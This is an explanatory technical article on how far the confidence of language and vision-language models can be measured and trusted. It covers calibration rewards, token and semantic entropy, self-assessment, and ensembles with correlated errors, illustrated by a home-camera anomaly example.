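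A model that accounts for how much families differ could have the ECG problem instead. Since anyone opening a back door at 2 a.m. may be a resident or a burglar, it could abstain on every such clip. With the same prompt for every home, it has no basis for abstaining only where "normal" would be wrong. Abstentions could help the company identify which types of event it needs to ask families about, but they can't replace the families' answers.

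### Rewarding an honest number

Prompts leave the model itself unchanged, while training can change the numbers it gives. An early attempt in 2022 trained GPT-3 to state a probability after each answer, using its accuracy on groups of similar questions as the target. Most recent methods use reinforcement learning, and many build on RLCR (reinforcement learning with calibration rewards), which Damani and colleagues at MIT published in 2025. The model writes an answer and a confidence q. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, the reward is

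R = y − (q − y)²

where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. The first term rewards accuracy, and the second is the Brier score for a single answer. If the answer has a probability p of being right, the expected reward is

p − [p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q²] = p² − (q − p)²

The last term is zero only when q equals p, so the model does best by stating the true probability. A scoring rule with this property is called proper. The table compares this rule with two other rewards for an answer that has a 70% chance of being right. One depends only on whether the answer is right. The other, which I'll label "bet", adds q for a right answer and subtracts q for a wrong one.

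| Stated confidence | Correctness only | Bet | RLCR |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.45 |
| 70% | 0.70 | 0.28 | 0.49 |
| 90% | 0.70 | 0.36 | 0.45 |
| 100% | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

Paying only for correctness makes the stated number irrelevant, and the bet pays most for exaggeration. Only RLCR pays most for the honest 70%.

The reward also favours the answer most likely to be correct. If the model's stated confidence matches its probability p of being correct, the expected reward is p², which is 0.49 for an answer with a 70% chance and 0.09 for one with a 30% chance. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) notes that Damani and colleagues proved, for a class of proper scoring rules, that the best policy is to give the most probable answer with a calibrated confidence.

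The logarithmic score, which adds ln q for a right answer and ln(1 − q) for a wrong one, is also proper, but it falls outside that class because it has no lower limit. A model with a 60% chance of being right that states 60% confidence would average 0.6 + 0.6 ln 0.6 + 0.4 ln 0.4 ≈ −0.07. It could get 0 by deliberately giving a wrong answer with 0% confidence. Under RLCR, answering with 60% confidence averages 0.36, so the deliberately wrong answer scores lower.

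### Better calibrated, but not always better sorted

The arithmetic shows what the reward favours, and experiments show how far training gets. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* trained three small text models on 10,000 questions and tested them on four sets, three of them unlike the training data. It compared RLCR with Rewarding Doubt, which also trains a stated confidence, and with the paper's own method, CSR. These are averages over the three models and four sets:

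| Training | Source of the confidence | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | Repeated answers | 0.21 | 0.76 |
| Correctness reward | Repeated answers | 0.22 | 0.77 |
| Rewarding Doubt | Stated number | 0.15 | 0.78 |
| RLCR | Stated number | 0.18 | 0.69 |
| CSR | Repeated answers | 0.12 | 0.84 |

The confidences that models stated after RLCR were better calibrated than the agreement among an untrained model's answers, but worse at ranking right answers above wrong ones. They were also unstable, with one RLCR-trained model giving clearly different confidences to responses that meant the same thing.

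CSR makes agreement among a model's answers a better sign of correctness, without asking the model to state its confidence as a number. It rewards a right answer for agreeing with the model's other attempts at the question, and a wrong answer for disagreeing with them. The drawback is that the user has to sample several answers to each question.

Two methods from late 2026 change the reward for stated confidence. *RL-ARC* (2026) also uses the confidence that the model expresses about its reasoning. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) adds a reward for coverage at a chosen risk, which depends on how answers to different questions rank. Removing the Brier term from this combined reward did little harm and sometimes helped.

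For pictures, *VL-Calibration* (2026) builds on the RLCR reward with a method that splits up the single confidence score. *Unified Multimodal Uncertain Inference* (2026) trains a model, CLUE, that is closer to what a camera company needs. CLUE receives a clip and a statement, which could be "this person lives here", and estimates the probability that the statement is true given only the clip.

CLUE has 100 special tokens, each representing a level of confidence. It is trained to spread probability over the tokens near a target value, and its estimate is the average of the levels, weighted by the tokens' probabilities. The targets come from a larger model, which judges each case five times. On video judged from the pictures alone, CLUE's mean squared error was 0.078, compared with 0.105 for a version of Qwen3-VL about ten times its size. That corresponds to a typical error of 28 percentage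 points instead of 32, a modest improvement. Qwen3-VL was still better at yes-or-no judgements, with 81% accuracy against CLUE's 75%.

The error measures how far CLUE's probabilities are from those that four human annotators gave, on clips about ten topics. A low error therefore means that CLUE's uncertainty is similar to the annotators', but it doesn't show that statements given 70% are true 70% of the time.

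### What a trained confidence has learned

A model trained to predict its own accuracy might learn to recognise its mistakes, or it might learn to use an easier cue that usually accompanies correct answers. In *LLMs learn different forms of metacognition*, Yax, Palminteri and Oudeyer (2026) tried to distinguish the two. They used ten small open-weight models and multiple-choice questions on science, medicine and arithmetic, with different topics for training and testing. Each model had to predict its accuracy before answering, so it couldn't do this by checking a finished answer.

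Before training, the stated confidence had almost no correlation with accuracy (0.04). After training, the correlation was 0.73. Part of the increase may come from the change in how confidence was obtained, since the trained confidence came from a probe on the model's hidden states instead of from its text.

The team compared this trained confidence with two quantities. Accuracy was the probability that the model gave to the right option. Consistency measured how concentrated its probabilities were on any one option, right or wrong:

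consistency = 1 − H / ln M

Here H is the entropy of the probabilities and M is the number of options. If a model gives 97% to one of four options and 1% to each of the others, its consistency is 0.88. Its accuracy is 0.97 if the favoured option is right and 0.01 if it is wrong.

On arithmetic, where the test questions closely resembled the training questions, trained confidence followed accuracy, with a correlation of 0.99 for Qwen3.5-9B. On medical topics absent from its training, the same model's confidence correlated more strongly with consistency (0.94) than with accuracy (0.81). It was often highly confident when it reliably picked the same wrong option. For models trained on arithmetic, confidence also switched to following consistency when the questions were about science or medicine.

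Yax and colleagues attribute this to the information a model can access. A model has access to how concentrated its own beliefs are on any question, so that signal carries over to new subjects. It can learn whether those beliefs are true only from feedback on similar questions, because training data contain falsehoods and a model may hold a false belief as firmly as a true one. The experiments tested only small models on short, text-only factual questions, so larger models that reason before answering may do better.

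If the finding also holds for home cameras, a model that always calls a cat in the garden abnormal would remain confident in that judgement in a household unlike those in its training data. Feedback from that household could correct this.

Feedback from other homes would reduce the loss from wrong decisions but not eliminate it. Suppose the company trains a model on labelled clips from thousands of homes until its stated confidence matches its accuracy on 2 a.m. door openings. In the earlier example of 100 homes with identical clips, where 30 families would call the event anomalous, the model would assign 70% confidence to "normal" every time. The earlier penalties were 1 for a needless alert and 5 for a missed incident. If the model assigned 95% confidence instead, the software would send no alerts, and the total loss would be 150. At 70%, the software would send an alert every time, and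 the loss would fall to 70, all from alerts to the 70 families who consider the event normal.

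## Can token probabilities and repeated answers reveal uncertainty?

Training a model to state its confidence requires labelled clips and access to the model's weights. A camera company that has neither may still be able to measure how the model distributes probability across possible tokens. It could also run the model on the same clip ten times and see how much the answers vary.

### The entropy of a token

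The simplest measures use the probabilities at a single position in the answer. Negative log-likelihood (NLL) depends only on the token that the model wrote, while entropy depends on every token it could have written:

NLLₗ = −ln p(yₗ)

Hₗ = −Σᵥ p(v) ln p(v)

Here yₗ is the token at position l, and v runs over the vocabulary. Each probability is conditional on the clip, the question and the text so far. Natural logarithms give the result in nats.

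In the earlier example, "normal" had a score of 2 and "abnormal" a score of 1. At a temperature of 1, "normal" has a probability of 73% and an NLL of 0.31 nats. The entropy is 0.58 nats, close to the maximum of 0.69 for two tokens. At a temperature of 0.1, the entropy falls to 0.0005 nats, which makes a close choice between the two words look certain.

A longer answer has one entropy value per token, and the software has to combine them. Suppose a 20-token description of the back-door clip has 19 tokens with an entropy of 0.05, and one token where the model is evenly split between "crowbar" and "umbrella". The mean entropy is 0.08, which hides the uncertainty at that token, but the maximum is 0.69. Seifi and colleagues compared twelve models and found that the maximum did slightly better than the mean.

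The company can answer at a low temperature and measure entropy at a higher one. For a one-token answer, it only needs to recompute the probabilities from the stored scores. For a longer answer, it has to generate a second text at the higher temperature, because each sampled token changes the probabilities of all later ones. The extra run is worthwhile for short answers, where raising the temperature from 0.1 to 1 increased the AUROC of maximum entropy from 0.62 to 0.75 in the same comparison.

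### Semantic entropy

Token entropy is also high when a model is merely undecided between "Paris" and "It's Paris". Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar introduced semantic entropy in 2023 to remove this kind of variation, and it became widely known through Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues (2024), in *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, published in *Nature*. It takes four steps:

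1. Draw several answers to the same question, typically five or ten, at a temperature of about 1.
2. For each pair of answers, have a language model judge whether each one entails the other. If both entailments hold, put the answers in the same group.
3. Give each group a probability, either from the likelihoods of its answers or from the share of answers it contains.
4. Compute the entropy over the groups.

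SE = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

If seven of ten answers to the back-door clip mean "normal" and three mean "anomalous", the semantic entropy is

−(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.3 ln 0.3) ≈ 0.61 nats

Ten answers with the same meaning give 0, and ten with different meanings give ln 10 ≈ 2.30.

Ten samples give only a rough estimate of how likely a model is to give each answer. A model that answers "normal" 95% of the time will produce ten "normal" answers in a row about 60% of the time (0.95¹⁰), and will then get the same score as a model that always answers "normal". For one-word answers, the token probabilities give the exact likelihood from a single run.

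The number of answer groups also affects the entropy score more than it should. In *Not All Inconsistency is Equal*, Shi, Yue and colleagues compare a set of varied but compatible answers, split 40/40/20, with a set of contradictory answers, split 60/40. The compatible set scores 1.522 bits and the contradictory set only 0.971. They propose measuring contradiction separately from variety, which usually improved the AUROC across 13 vision-language models, but often by only about 0.01.

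Kernel language entropy, which Nikitin and colleagues introduced in 2024, replaces the all-or-nothing groups with degrees of similarity. Semantic entropy puts "A man in a dark coat opens the door" and "An adult opens the door" in separate groups, as if they had nothing in common, because only the first entails the other. Kernel language entropy links each pair of answers with a weight of 0, 1 or 2, the number of answers in the pair that entail the other. It then converts the links to a matrix whose eigenvalues add up to 1, and computes the entropy of the eigenvalues as if they were the probabilities of groups. It needs no token probabilities, so it also works with models that return only text.

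A method called UMPIRE, which Lau, Dao and colleagues (2026) present in *Uncertainty Quantification for Multimodal Large Language Models with Incoherence-adjusted Semantic Volume*, avoids the second language model altogether. It uses the vector that the multimodal model itself produces at the end of each answer:

V = (1/2k) ln det(ΦΦᵀ + εI) + (α/k) Σᵢ (1 − pᵢ)

k is the number of answers, and Φ is a table with one row for each answer's vector. The determinant measures the volume that the vectors span, which is large when they point in different directions and almost zero when they coincide. I is the identity matrix, and the small constant ε keeps the logarithm finite. In the second term, pᵢ is the probability of answer i, and α sets the balance between the terms. The average of 1 − pᵢ estimates how often two new answers would differ. If a model gives one answer 73% of the time and another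 27% of the time, two new answers would differ about 39% of the time (1 − 0.73² − 0.27² ≈ 0.39).

On eight sets of questions about images, speech and video, UMPIRE had an average AUROC of 0.81, compared with 0.77 for semantic entropy. The gap was wider on the one video set, where UMPIRE scored 0.82 and semantic entropy 0.72. The models tested were fairly old, and the video model had only 7 billion parameters.

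### Why the same picture gives the same answer

Repeated sampling only varies which tokens the software draws, so it misses errors that the model repeats, such as "Japanese dish". *Visual Semantic Entropy* (Ta, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar example, in which a model called a bag in a photo a "pouch" in every sample.

They suspected the cause lay in the vectors the model computes for the picture. To test this, they collected questions that Qwen2.5-VL had answered wrongly on VILP, a benchmark whose harder pictures contradict the answer suggested by the question's wording. They converted the final vector for each piece of the picture into probabilities over the vocabulary and averaged the entropies of these distributions. A low average means the model's reading of the picture is definite, whether or not it is correct.

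Since all the answers were wrong, a good uncertainty score would have been high for all of them. Semantic entropy was high only for the pictures with the least definite readings. For the fifth with the most definite readings, it stayed low until the team added random noise to the pictures, which raised it by an average of 0.16. The team repeated the test with a second model and a second benchmark, and entropy rose in all four combinations of model and benchmark, though in one the increase could have been chance.

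Other methods try to get more varied answers by rewording the question, sometimes while also altering the picture. Ta and colleagues found that when both changed, the variation came more from the wording than from the picture. They paired every rewording with every noisy copy of a picture, grouped the answers by meaning and checked how many answers in each group shared a wording or a noisy copy. With Qwen2.5-VL, an average of 54% of a group's answers came from a single wording, while 39% came from a single noisy copy. The share from a single wording was also larger for the other three models, though only by three points for Gemma 3.

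This comparison depends on how strong the changes are. The noise was mild, and stronger noise would presumably have accounted for more of the variation. Sensitivity to wording can be a useful warning sign, since Cox and colleagues found that paraphrasing improved uncertainty estimates for text models, but it doesn't show whether the picture is ambiguous.

Visual Semantic Entropy therefore keeps the question fixed and changes only the picture. The model first answers the original at a temperature of 0. It then answers ten mildly noisy copies, once each, at a temperature of 1. The software groups these ten answers by meaning, picks the most typical answer in each group and computes

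U = Σ wⱼ wₖ d(j, k), summed over all j ≠ k

where wₖ is the share of answers in group k and d is the distance in meaning between two typical answers. For a split of seven to three between "normal" and "anomalous", with a distance of 1, the score is 2 × 0.7 × 0.3 = 0.42. If the two answers were "bag" and "pouch", with a distance of 0.2, it would be only 0.08.

The table gives AUROCs for detecting wrong answers. A-OKVQA's questions are about ordinary photos and require general knowledge, and the other two benchmarks use misleading pictures.

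| Benchmark | Model | Semantic entropy | Visual Semantic Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|
| A-OKVQA | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.70 | 0.78 |
| A-OKVQA | Gemma 3 | 0.73 | 0.78 |
| VILP | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.54 | 0.65 |
| VILP | Gemma 3 | 0.66 | 0.67 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Qwen2.5-VL | 0.73 | 0.83 |
| VLMs Are Biased | Gemma 3 | 0.70 | 0.78 |

Most of the gain came from the noise, which raised Qwen2.5-VL's AUROC on A-OKVQA from 0.70 to 0.76 when added to ordinary semantic entropy. The new formula added another 0.02.

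It is less clear that the score measures visual ambiguity. In one check, adding noise only to the objects mentioned in the question and answer gave an AUROC of 0.79. Adding noise everywhere except on those objects still gave 0.75, which is better than semantic entropy without noise. Part of the method's success may therefore come from detecting answers that are easy to disturb for any reason.

Adding slight noise to the back-door clip could help reveal uncertainty if the model can barely tell a crowbar from an umbrella. It can't help show whether the model is unsure who lives in the house, because the adult in the clip is unknown with or without the noise.

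### Which measure works at which length

Developers of a new measure usually test it on a few models and one type of answer. Seifi and colleagues compared the main methods under the same conditions on twelve open-weight models from the InternVL and Qwen-VL series, with 2 billion to 72 billion parameters. They took questions from five benchmarks and used MM-Vet twice, once asking for brief answers and once for detailed ones. They used GPT-4o to judge which answers were right.

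The table shows average AUROCs over the twelve models. It also shows how many times the multimodal model runs for each question, including the run that produces the answer.

| Method | Cost | Short answers | Sentences | Long answers | All |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Allowed "unknown" | 1 | 0.61 | 0.67 | 0.54 | 0.60 |
| Stated confidence | 1 | 0.58 | 0.62 | 0.61 | 0.60 |
| Maximum token entropy, temperature 0.1 | 1 | 0.62 | 0.60 | 0.56 | 0.60 |
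| Maximum token entropy, temperature 1 | 2 | 0.75 | 0.64 | 0.57 | 0.67 |
| P(true) | 2 | 0.69 | 0.72 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Semantic entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.72 | 0.71 |
| Kernel language entropy, 10 samples | 11 | 0.76 | 0.68 | 0.74 | 0.74 |

For short answers, token entropy at a temperature of 1 was almost as good as the best method, kernel language entropy, and used less than a fifth of the compute. Kernel language entropy's narrow lead came from the brief free-form answers on MM-Vet. On the harder multiple-choice set, token entropy scored 0.72 and kernel language entropy 0.68. Repeated sampling adds little on multiple-choice questions, where ten samples fell into an average of only 1.4 groups on one benchmark and 2.3 on the other.

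P(true), in which the model judges its own answer, did best on single sentences. Seifi and colleagues suggest this is because a sentence usually contains one fact, which a single true-or-false verdict can cover. Long answers contain many facts, so the entropy of one token indicates little about whether the whole answer is right. Sampled long answers also vary more in meaning, which gives the semantic methods more variation to measure.

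The two versions of MM-Vet contain the same questions, so comparing them helps isolate the effect of answer length. When the prompt asked for detailed answers instead of brief ones, token entropy fell from 0.74 to 0.57, while P(true) rose from 0.63 to 0.73. A camera company that switches from one-word verdicts to written descriptions may therefore need a different uncertainty score, even if it keeps the same model.

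Model size mainly affects P(true). Its average AUROC rose from 0.66 for models with 2 billion parameters to 0.71 for those with 7 or 8 billion and 0.75 for the largest, while the AUROC of kernel language entropy stayed between 0.73 and 0.75. On long answers, the largest models scored 0.76 with P(true), which needs two runs, and 0.72 with kernel language entropy, which needs eleven. The trend may continue in larger models, but the study did not include the leading commercial ones.

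These results suggest choosing the method by answer length. The team built a router that uses token entropy at a temperature of 1 for answers of up to five words and P(true) for longer ones. The router requires two runs, and its average AUROC of 0.74 matches that of kernel language entropy.

In a third run, the model answers the question again but may reply "unknown". If it does, the software flags the original answer whatever its score. This further raised the average AUROC to 0.79, with the largest gains on short answers (0.81) and sentences (0.79). The "unknown" replies are a poor signal on their own, but they catch errors that the other scores miss.

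The router needs token probabilities, so a company can't use it unmodified with a model that returns only text. The benchmarks also contain general questions with reference answers, but no questions about anything like a household's habits.

### How many questions can a system answer?

An AUROC of 0.79 doesn't show how many questions a system could answer at an acceptable error rate. With perfect ranking, the largest share it could answer is accuracy divided by (1 − risk), the formula given earlier. The table shows how close the best single method came to that limit when up to 20% of its answers could be wrong.

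| Answer length | Accuracy | Ceiling on coverage | Best coverage reached | Share of the ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short | 62.0% | 0.78 | 0.51 (kernel language entropy) | 66% |
| Sentence | 68.7% | 0.86 | 0.65 (P(true)) | 76% |
| Long | 55.6% | 0.70 | 0.36 (P(true)) | 52% |

Out of 1,000 questions that call for long answers, the models would get an average of 556 right. At a 20% error rate, a system with perfect ranking could give 695 answers, 139 of them wrong. The best method could give only 360, 288 of them right, and would withhold the other 268 right answers. Few companies would accept even that 20% error rate, and the router did no better on long answers.

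Using a stronger model improved coverage more than using a better scoring method. Averaged over the methods, coverage at 20% risk ranged from 0.20 for the weakest model to 0.61 for the strongest, mostly because the strongest was right more often. Average coverage by method ranged only from 0.17 to 0.46.

### Consistent answers can be consistently wrong

Chen, Da and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, a paper at the machine learning conference ICML, object to the whole approach, arguing that the mainstream methods are a form of clustering without labels. Semantic entropy and related methods measure how tightly a model's answers cluster, without comparing them with the facts. The paper extends the argument to P(true), which it says tests whether an answer fits the model's existing beliefs. The evidence for this extension is weaker, mainly a plot of one model's hidden states on one dataset.

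Chen and colleagues also show that the methods flag different answers as uncertain. They used three methods to select the most uncertain tenth of a set of science questions for a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. The overlap they report means that P(true) flagged only about 15 of every 100 questions flagged by semantic entropy, compared with about 10 expected by chance. They take this as a sign that the scores don't measure any real quantity. But methods that catch different errors would also overlap little, and could be worth combining, as the success of the "unknown" run in the router suggests.

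Errors that a model repeats every time are the more serious problem. In *Too Consistent to Detect*, Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025) drew 15 extra answers to each question and separated errors repeated in all 15 from errors that varied. For Llama 3.1 8B on science questions, semantic entropy detected the varying errors with an AUROC of 0.88 and the repeated ones with 0.46.

A figure of about 0.5 or lower is almost inevitable for the repeated errors, because entropy is 0 when all the answers agree, so a wrong answer can at best tie with a right one. Other methods also struggled, which is more informative. P(true) fell from 0.76 to 0.63, and even a detector trained on the model's hidden states, with labels for right and wrong answers, fell from 0.92 to 0.79. Varying errors became much rarer as models grew from 1 billion to 72 billion parameters, but repeated ones did not. Larger models may therefore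 make fewer mistakes overall, but sampling will miss a greater share of those that remain.

Agreement between repeated answers is a less reliable sign of correctness if a model often repeats the same wrong answer. *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) analysed 265,000 answers that participants in a graduate course collected from three versions of GPT-4.1. Agreement correlated positively with correctness in all twelve comparisons, but only weakly to moderately, from 0.20 to 0.59.

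On graduate-level science questions, the full GPT-4.1 gave the same answer at least 80% of the time in 77% of cases, but 48% of those answers were wrong. Keeping only these high-agreement answers would have raised its accuracy from 48% to 52%. For the smaller GPT-4.1 mini with step-by-step reasoning, the same filter would have raised accuracy from 58% to 72%. These models are no longer current, and the questions were chosen to be hard, but the results show that agreement can be a much better guide to accuracy for one model than for another in the same family.

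A model's repeated samples may agree on a wrong answer because the model has a fixed preference for it. *Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) reanalysed the GPT-4.1 data. On the multiple-choice questions, a preferred answer to each question was enough to explain 81% to 93% of the agreement among wrong answers. In that case, drawing more samples measures the preference more precisely but doesn't show whether the preferred answer is correct.

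Newer models usually reason before they answer, which makes their errors more alike. Althoubi (2026), in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*, tested two Qwen3 models, each with reasoning on and off and its weights unchanged. In all ten comparisons, reasoning made two wrong answers to the same problem more likely to match. For the larger model on a ten-option test, the chance of a match rose from 59% to 77%. But reasoning also prevented many errors. On average, the share of problems that the model got wrong more than half the time fell from 37% to 14%.

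Semantic entropy also does badly on questions that invite common misconceptions. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of such questions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) reports an AUROC of 0.58 for semantic entropy, compared with 0.77 to 0.92 for probes on the models' hidden states.

Defenders of these methods can reply that nobody designed them to catch repeated errors. Farquhar and colleagues limited their claim to "confabulations", which are wrong answers that vary arbitrarily, and Lau and colleagues explicitly excluded cases where a model repeats the same wrong answer. A Bayesian might add that an uncertainty score should describe what the model believes, and a model with a firm false belief really is certain. Chen and colleagues accept this distinction in theory but reply that such a score is no safeguard in practice.

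Consistency is related to truth, though critics are right that no measure of it can expose an error that a model repeats every time. Consistency measures predict whether answers are correct with AUROCs of 0.7 to 0.8, well above chance. Nakkiran and colleagues' argument about next-token training also gives a reason to expect this link in base models. Their argument doesn't cover post-trained models, so the critics' objection applies most strongly to the assistants that companies use.

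Chen and colleagues reply that easy cases inflate the AUROC. They recommend also reporting how many errors a score catches when it wrongly flags fewer than 0.1% of correct answers, which would show whether it detects confident mistakes.

Token entropy may keep some information that repeated answers lose. *The Alignment Paradox* (2026) looked only at answers to which a model had given a probability of at least 95%. Agreement among ten samples was almost useless for finding the errors, with AUROCs of 0.54 for a Mistral model and 0.52 for a Qwen model. The entropy of the final layer's token probabilities did better, with AUROCs of 0.69 and 0.73. Ten samples will often all be "normal" whether the model gives that answer a probability of 96% or 99.9%, but the entropy differs between the two cases.

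For contextual anomalies, either measure can at most identify a type of clip that needs more information. In the earlier example of 100 homes with identical clips, 70 of the families would call the event normal. If a model's answers followed that split, each home's clip would have a semantic entropy of about 0.61 nats, while a clip of an empty driveway would have 0. The company would learn that it needs household details for the door but not for the driveway. It would not learn this if post-training had pushed the model to answer "normal" every time.

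## What do several models together reveal that one does not?

If post-training has pushed a model to call every 2 a.m. door opening normal, running it ten more times will produce the same answer. A second model with different training might answer "abnormal", which would at least show that one of the two is wrong. Researchers call a group of models that answer the same question an ensemble.

The idea is older than today's language models. *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles* (2016) made it a standard tool for neural networks. Developers train the same network several times from different random starting weights and average the predicted probabilities. The networks tend to agree on inputs like their training data, because the data constrain them all in the same way, but they can differ more on unfamiliar inputs.

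### Splitting the entropy

An ensemble can separate two kinds of doubt that a single probability mixes together. Let p₁ to p_M be the probabilities that M models give to the possible answers, and p̄ their average. Then

H(p̄) = (1/M) Σₘ H(pₘ) + disagreement

The left side is the total entropy. The first term on the right is the average of the members' entropies, and the second is their disagreement, which makes up the rest of the total. *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), a review, treats the first term as aleatoric uncertainty and the second as epistemic.

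Suppose two models judge four clips from the back-door camera, with entropy in nats:

| Clip | "Normal", model A | "Normal", model B | Total | Average member | Disagreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult seen only from behind | 50% | 50% | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0 |
| Adult with a crowbar or umbrella | 99% | 1% | 0.69 | 0.06 | 0.64 |
| Adult carrying a large bag | 90% | 50% | 0.61 | 0.51 | 0.10 |
| Empty garden | 99% | 99% | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0 |

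The split distinguishes the first two clips, even though the average probability of "normal" is 50% for both. For the first, the company needs to find out who lives in the house. For the second, it needs a model that can recognise a crowbar in infrared footage.

*Variance-Gated Ensembles* (2026) points out that the disagreement term is zero when the ensemble members agree. This is true even if they are all wrong, so a low value does not prove that they know the answer.

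The split also depends on the members' probabilities being well calibrated, and those of post-trained models often aren't. Suppose one model is 99% sure that a cat alone in the garden is abnormal, and another is 99% sure that it is normal. Their disagreement is 0.64, which counts as epistemic, yet no amount of training would reveal whether this family lets its cat out. *On Information-Theoretic Measures of Predictive Uncertainty* (2024) collects further objections to total entropy, including that it is unsuitable for text generated token by token and for assessing one particular model.

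### One model with several adapters

Full ensembles of large language models are rare because they require so much memory and training. A model with 7 billion parameters takes up about 14 gigabytes at two bytes per parameter, so five would need about 70 gigabytes, and each would need its own training. In *LoRA ensembles for large language model fine-tuning*, Wang, Aitchison and Rudolph (2023) proposed keeping one copy of the model and training several small add-ons for it.

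The add-ons use low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which leaves a weight matrix W unchanged and adds the product of two thin matrices:

W′ = W + BA

A weight matrix W with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns contains about 16.8 million weights. An adapter of rank 8 needs only 2 × 4,096 × 8 = 65,536, or 0.4% as many. Each adapter makes the shared model behave slightly differently, so five adapters give an ensemble of five members. The ensembles consistently improved both accuracy and uncertainty estimates.

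*LoRA-Ensemble* (2024) reports better results than ensembles of separate full networks on tasks such as labelling images, and attributes this to greater diversity among the adapters. In *Bayesian Sparse Low-Rank Adaptation for Large Language Model Uncertainty Estimation*, Zhang, Ren and colleagues (2026) use a single adapter and randomly switch parts of it off, which makes each run act somewhat like a different ensemble member.

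However, all the adapters share one base model. If that model learned to classify crowbars as umbrellas, every member inherits the mistake unless fine-tuning corrects it. Kirsch (2024) found in *(Implicit) Ensembles of Ensembles* that disagreement between networks also shrinks as the networks grow. He suggests this is because a large network already behaves like an average of many smaller ones. Averages of 100 independent guesses have a hundredth of the variance of single guesses, so two such averages will nearly match even if the guesses are poor. Larger networks could therefore agree more without being more accurate.

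Adapters also require labelled examples and access to the model's weights. A camera company that rents its model usually can't access the weights, but it can rent models from other companies.

### Asking other companies' models

A panel of models from different vendors needs no training, and it can work with text alone. Hamidieh, Thost and colleagues (2026), in *Complementing Self-Consistency with Cross-Model Disagreement for Uncertainty Quantification*, start from the spread of one model's answers and add a term for how far they are from the answers of the rest of the panel:

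AU = 1 − average similarity among the model's own answers

TU = 1 − average similarity between its answers and the other models' answers

EU = TU − AU

If a model answers "normal" ten times out of ten, its aleatoric uncertainty (AU) is 0. If 60% of the other models' answers are "abnormal", and similarity is 1 for matching verdicts and 0 otherwise, total uncertainty (TU) and epistemic uncertainty (EU) are both 0.6.

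The team tested five models with 7 to 9 billion parameters on ten text tasks. To keep the number of answers equal, it compared ten answers from one model with two answers from each of the five. Averaged over the models, TU had a higher AUROC than AU on every task, with the largest gain (0.15) on questions that require combining facts from several documents. For GPT-4o on SimpleQA, TU raised the AUROC from 0.59 to 0.70.

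Among the 5% of answers with the lowest AU, EU was higher for wrong answers than for right ones. These wrong answers are the confident, repeated errors that resampling one model can't detect.

The panel helped less with maths problems, where rejecting the most uncertain tenth by TU gave slightly lower accuracy than rejecting by AU (53.3% against 54.0%). The panel also does badly when many different answers are right, as with summaries. Hamidieh and colleagues warn that disagreement will understate uncertainty if its models share training data.

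### Models that are wrong together

If three models are each right 80% of the time and make errors independently, a majority vote is right 0.8³ + 3 × 0.8² × 0.2 = 89.6% of the time. If they always make errors together, the vote is still right 80% of the time, and their agreement adds no information to one model's answer.

Different models' errors are partly correlated. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared models' answers to multiple-choice questions. On one leaderboard with 71 models, when two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. On another with 349 models, they did so 42% of the time, compared with 13% by chance.

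Shared training data is a likely cause of errors that several models have in common. Developers draw on much of the same public text, so a false belief that is common online can end up in all their models. If thousands of pages say that a cat outdoors alone is in danger, models from three developers may all flag the cat, and the company using them will mistake one widespread opinion for three independent ones.

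Kim and colleagues found that models from the same company, or with the same base architecture, made more similar errors. More accurate models also did, even when they came from different companies. These results don't isolate the effect of training data, since a tempting wrong option or a mislabelled question could also produce matching errors.

A standard formula converts the average correlation ρ between errors into an effective number of independent votes for a panel of k models:

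effective votes = k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) measured a correlation of 0.39, which makes nine models worth about 2.2 votes. An infinite panel with that correlation would be worth only 1/0.39, or about 2.6 votes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found that the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions had an average correlation of 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between human forecasters. By the same formula, those three models are worth about 1.2 forecasters.

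Models that take images also tend to get the same questions wrong. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 of them from eight families on questions about photos. The correlation between their errors was 0.67 within a family and still 0.53 between families. On VQAv2, the 17 models were equivalent to about three independent voters, and a weighted vote beat the best single model by only 0.41 percentage points. On 2.5% of the questions, the best model was right but the others outvoted it.

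Choosing models of different strength may make their errors more independent than choosing models from different providers. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), models judged which of two responses was better. Leading models from different providers had an error correlation of 0.42, about the same as among Gemini models (0.40). The correlation between a leading model and an open-weight one was only 0.07. But weaker models also make more mistakes, and the most independent panel did not always give the most accurate vote.

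Combining models can even lower accuracy. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), 15 models voting together got 84.3% of the questions right, while the best of them alone got 90.5%. Smith and Ferrie (2026), in *Is model self-assessment enough for diverse LVLM ensembles?*, tested 24 combinations of vision-language models on 20 datasets, always choosing the answer with the highest model confidence. Some combinations did worse than their best member. Smith and Ferrie suggest starting with several runs of one strong model. This is sensible for getting better answers, but it doesn't help expose an error that the strong model repeats.

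Correlations between pairs of models also don't determine how often a whole panel fails. For example, three models might each judge four clips. In one case, they are all right on the first clip, and a different pair is wrong on each of the others. In another case, they are all wrong on the first clip, and a different single model is wrong on each of the others. In both cases, each model is wrong on two clips and each pair is wrong together on one. But the share of clips that all three models get wrong is 0% in the first case and 25% in the second.

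Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, measured the share of problems that every model gets wrong, using 67 models from 21 providers. All 67 failed on 17 of 330 maths problems (5.2%), more than twice as many as the correlations between pairs of models predicted. Voting among the models cannot produce the right answer to those problems, and if the models also agree on the same wrong answer, measuring their disagreement will not reveal the error.

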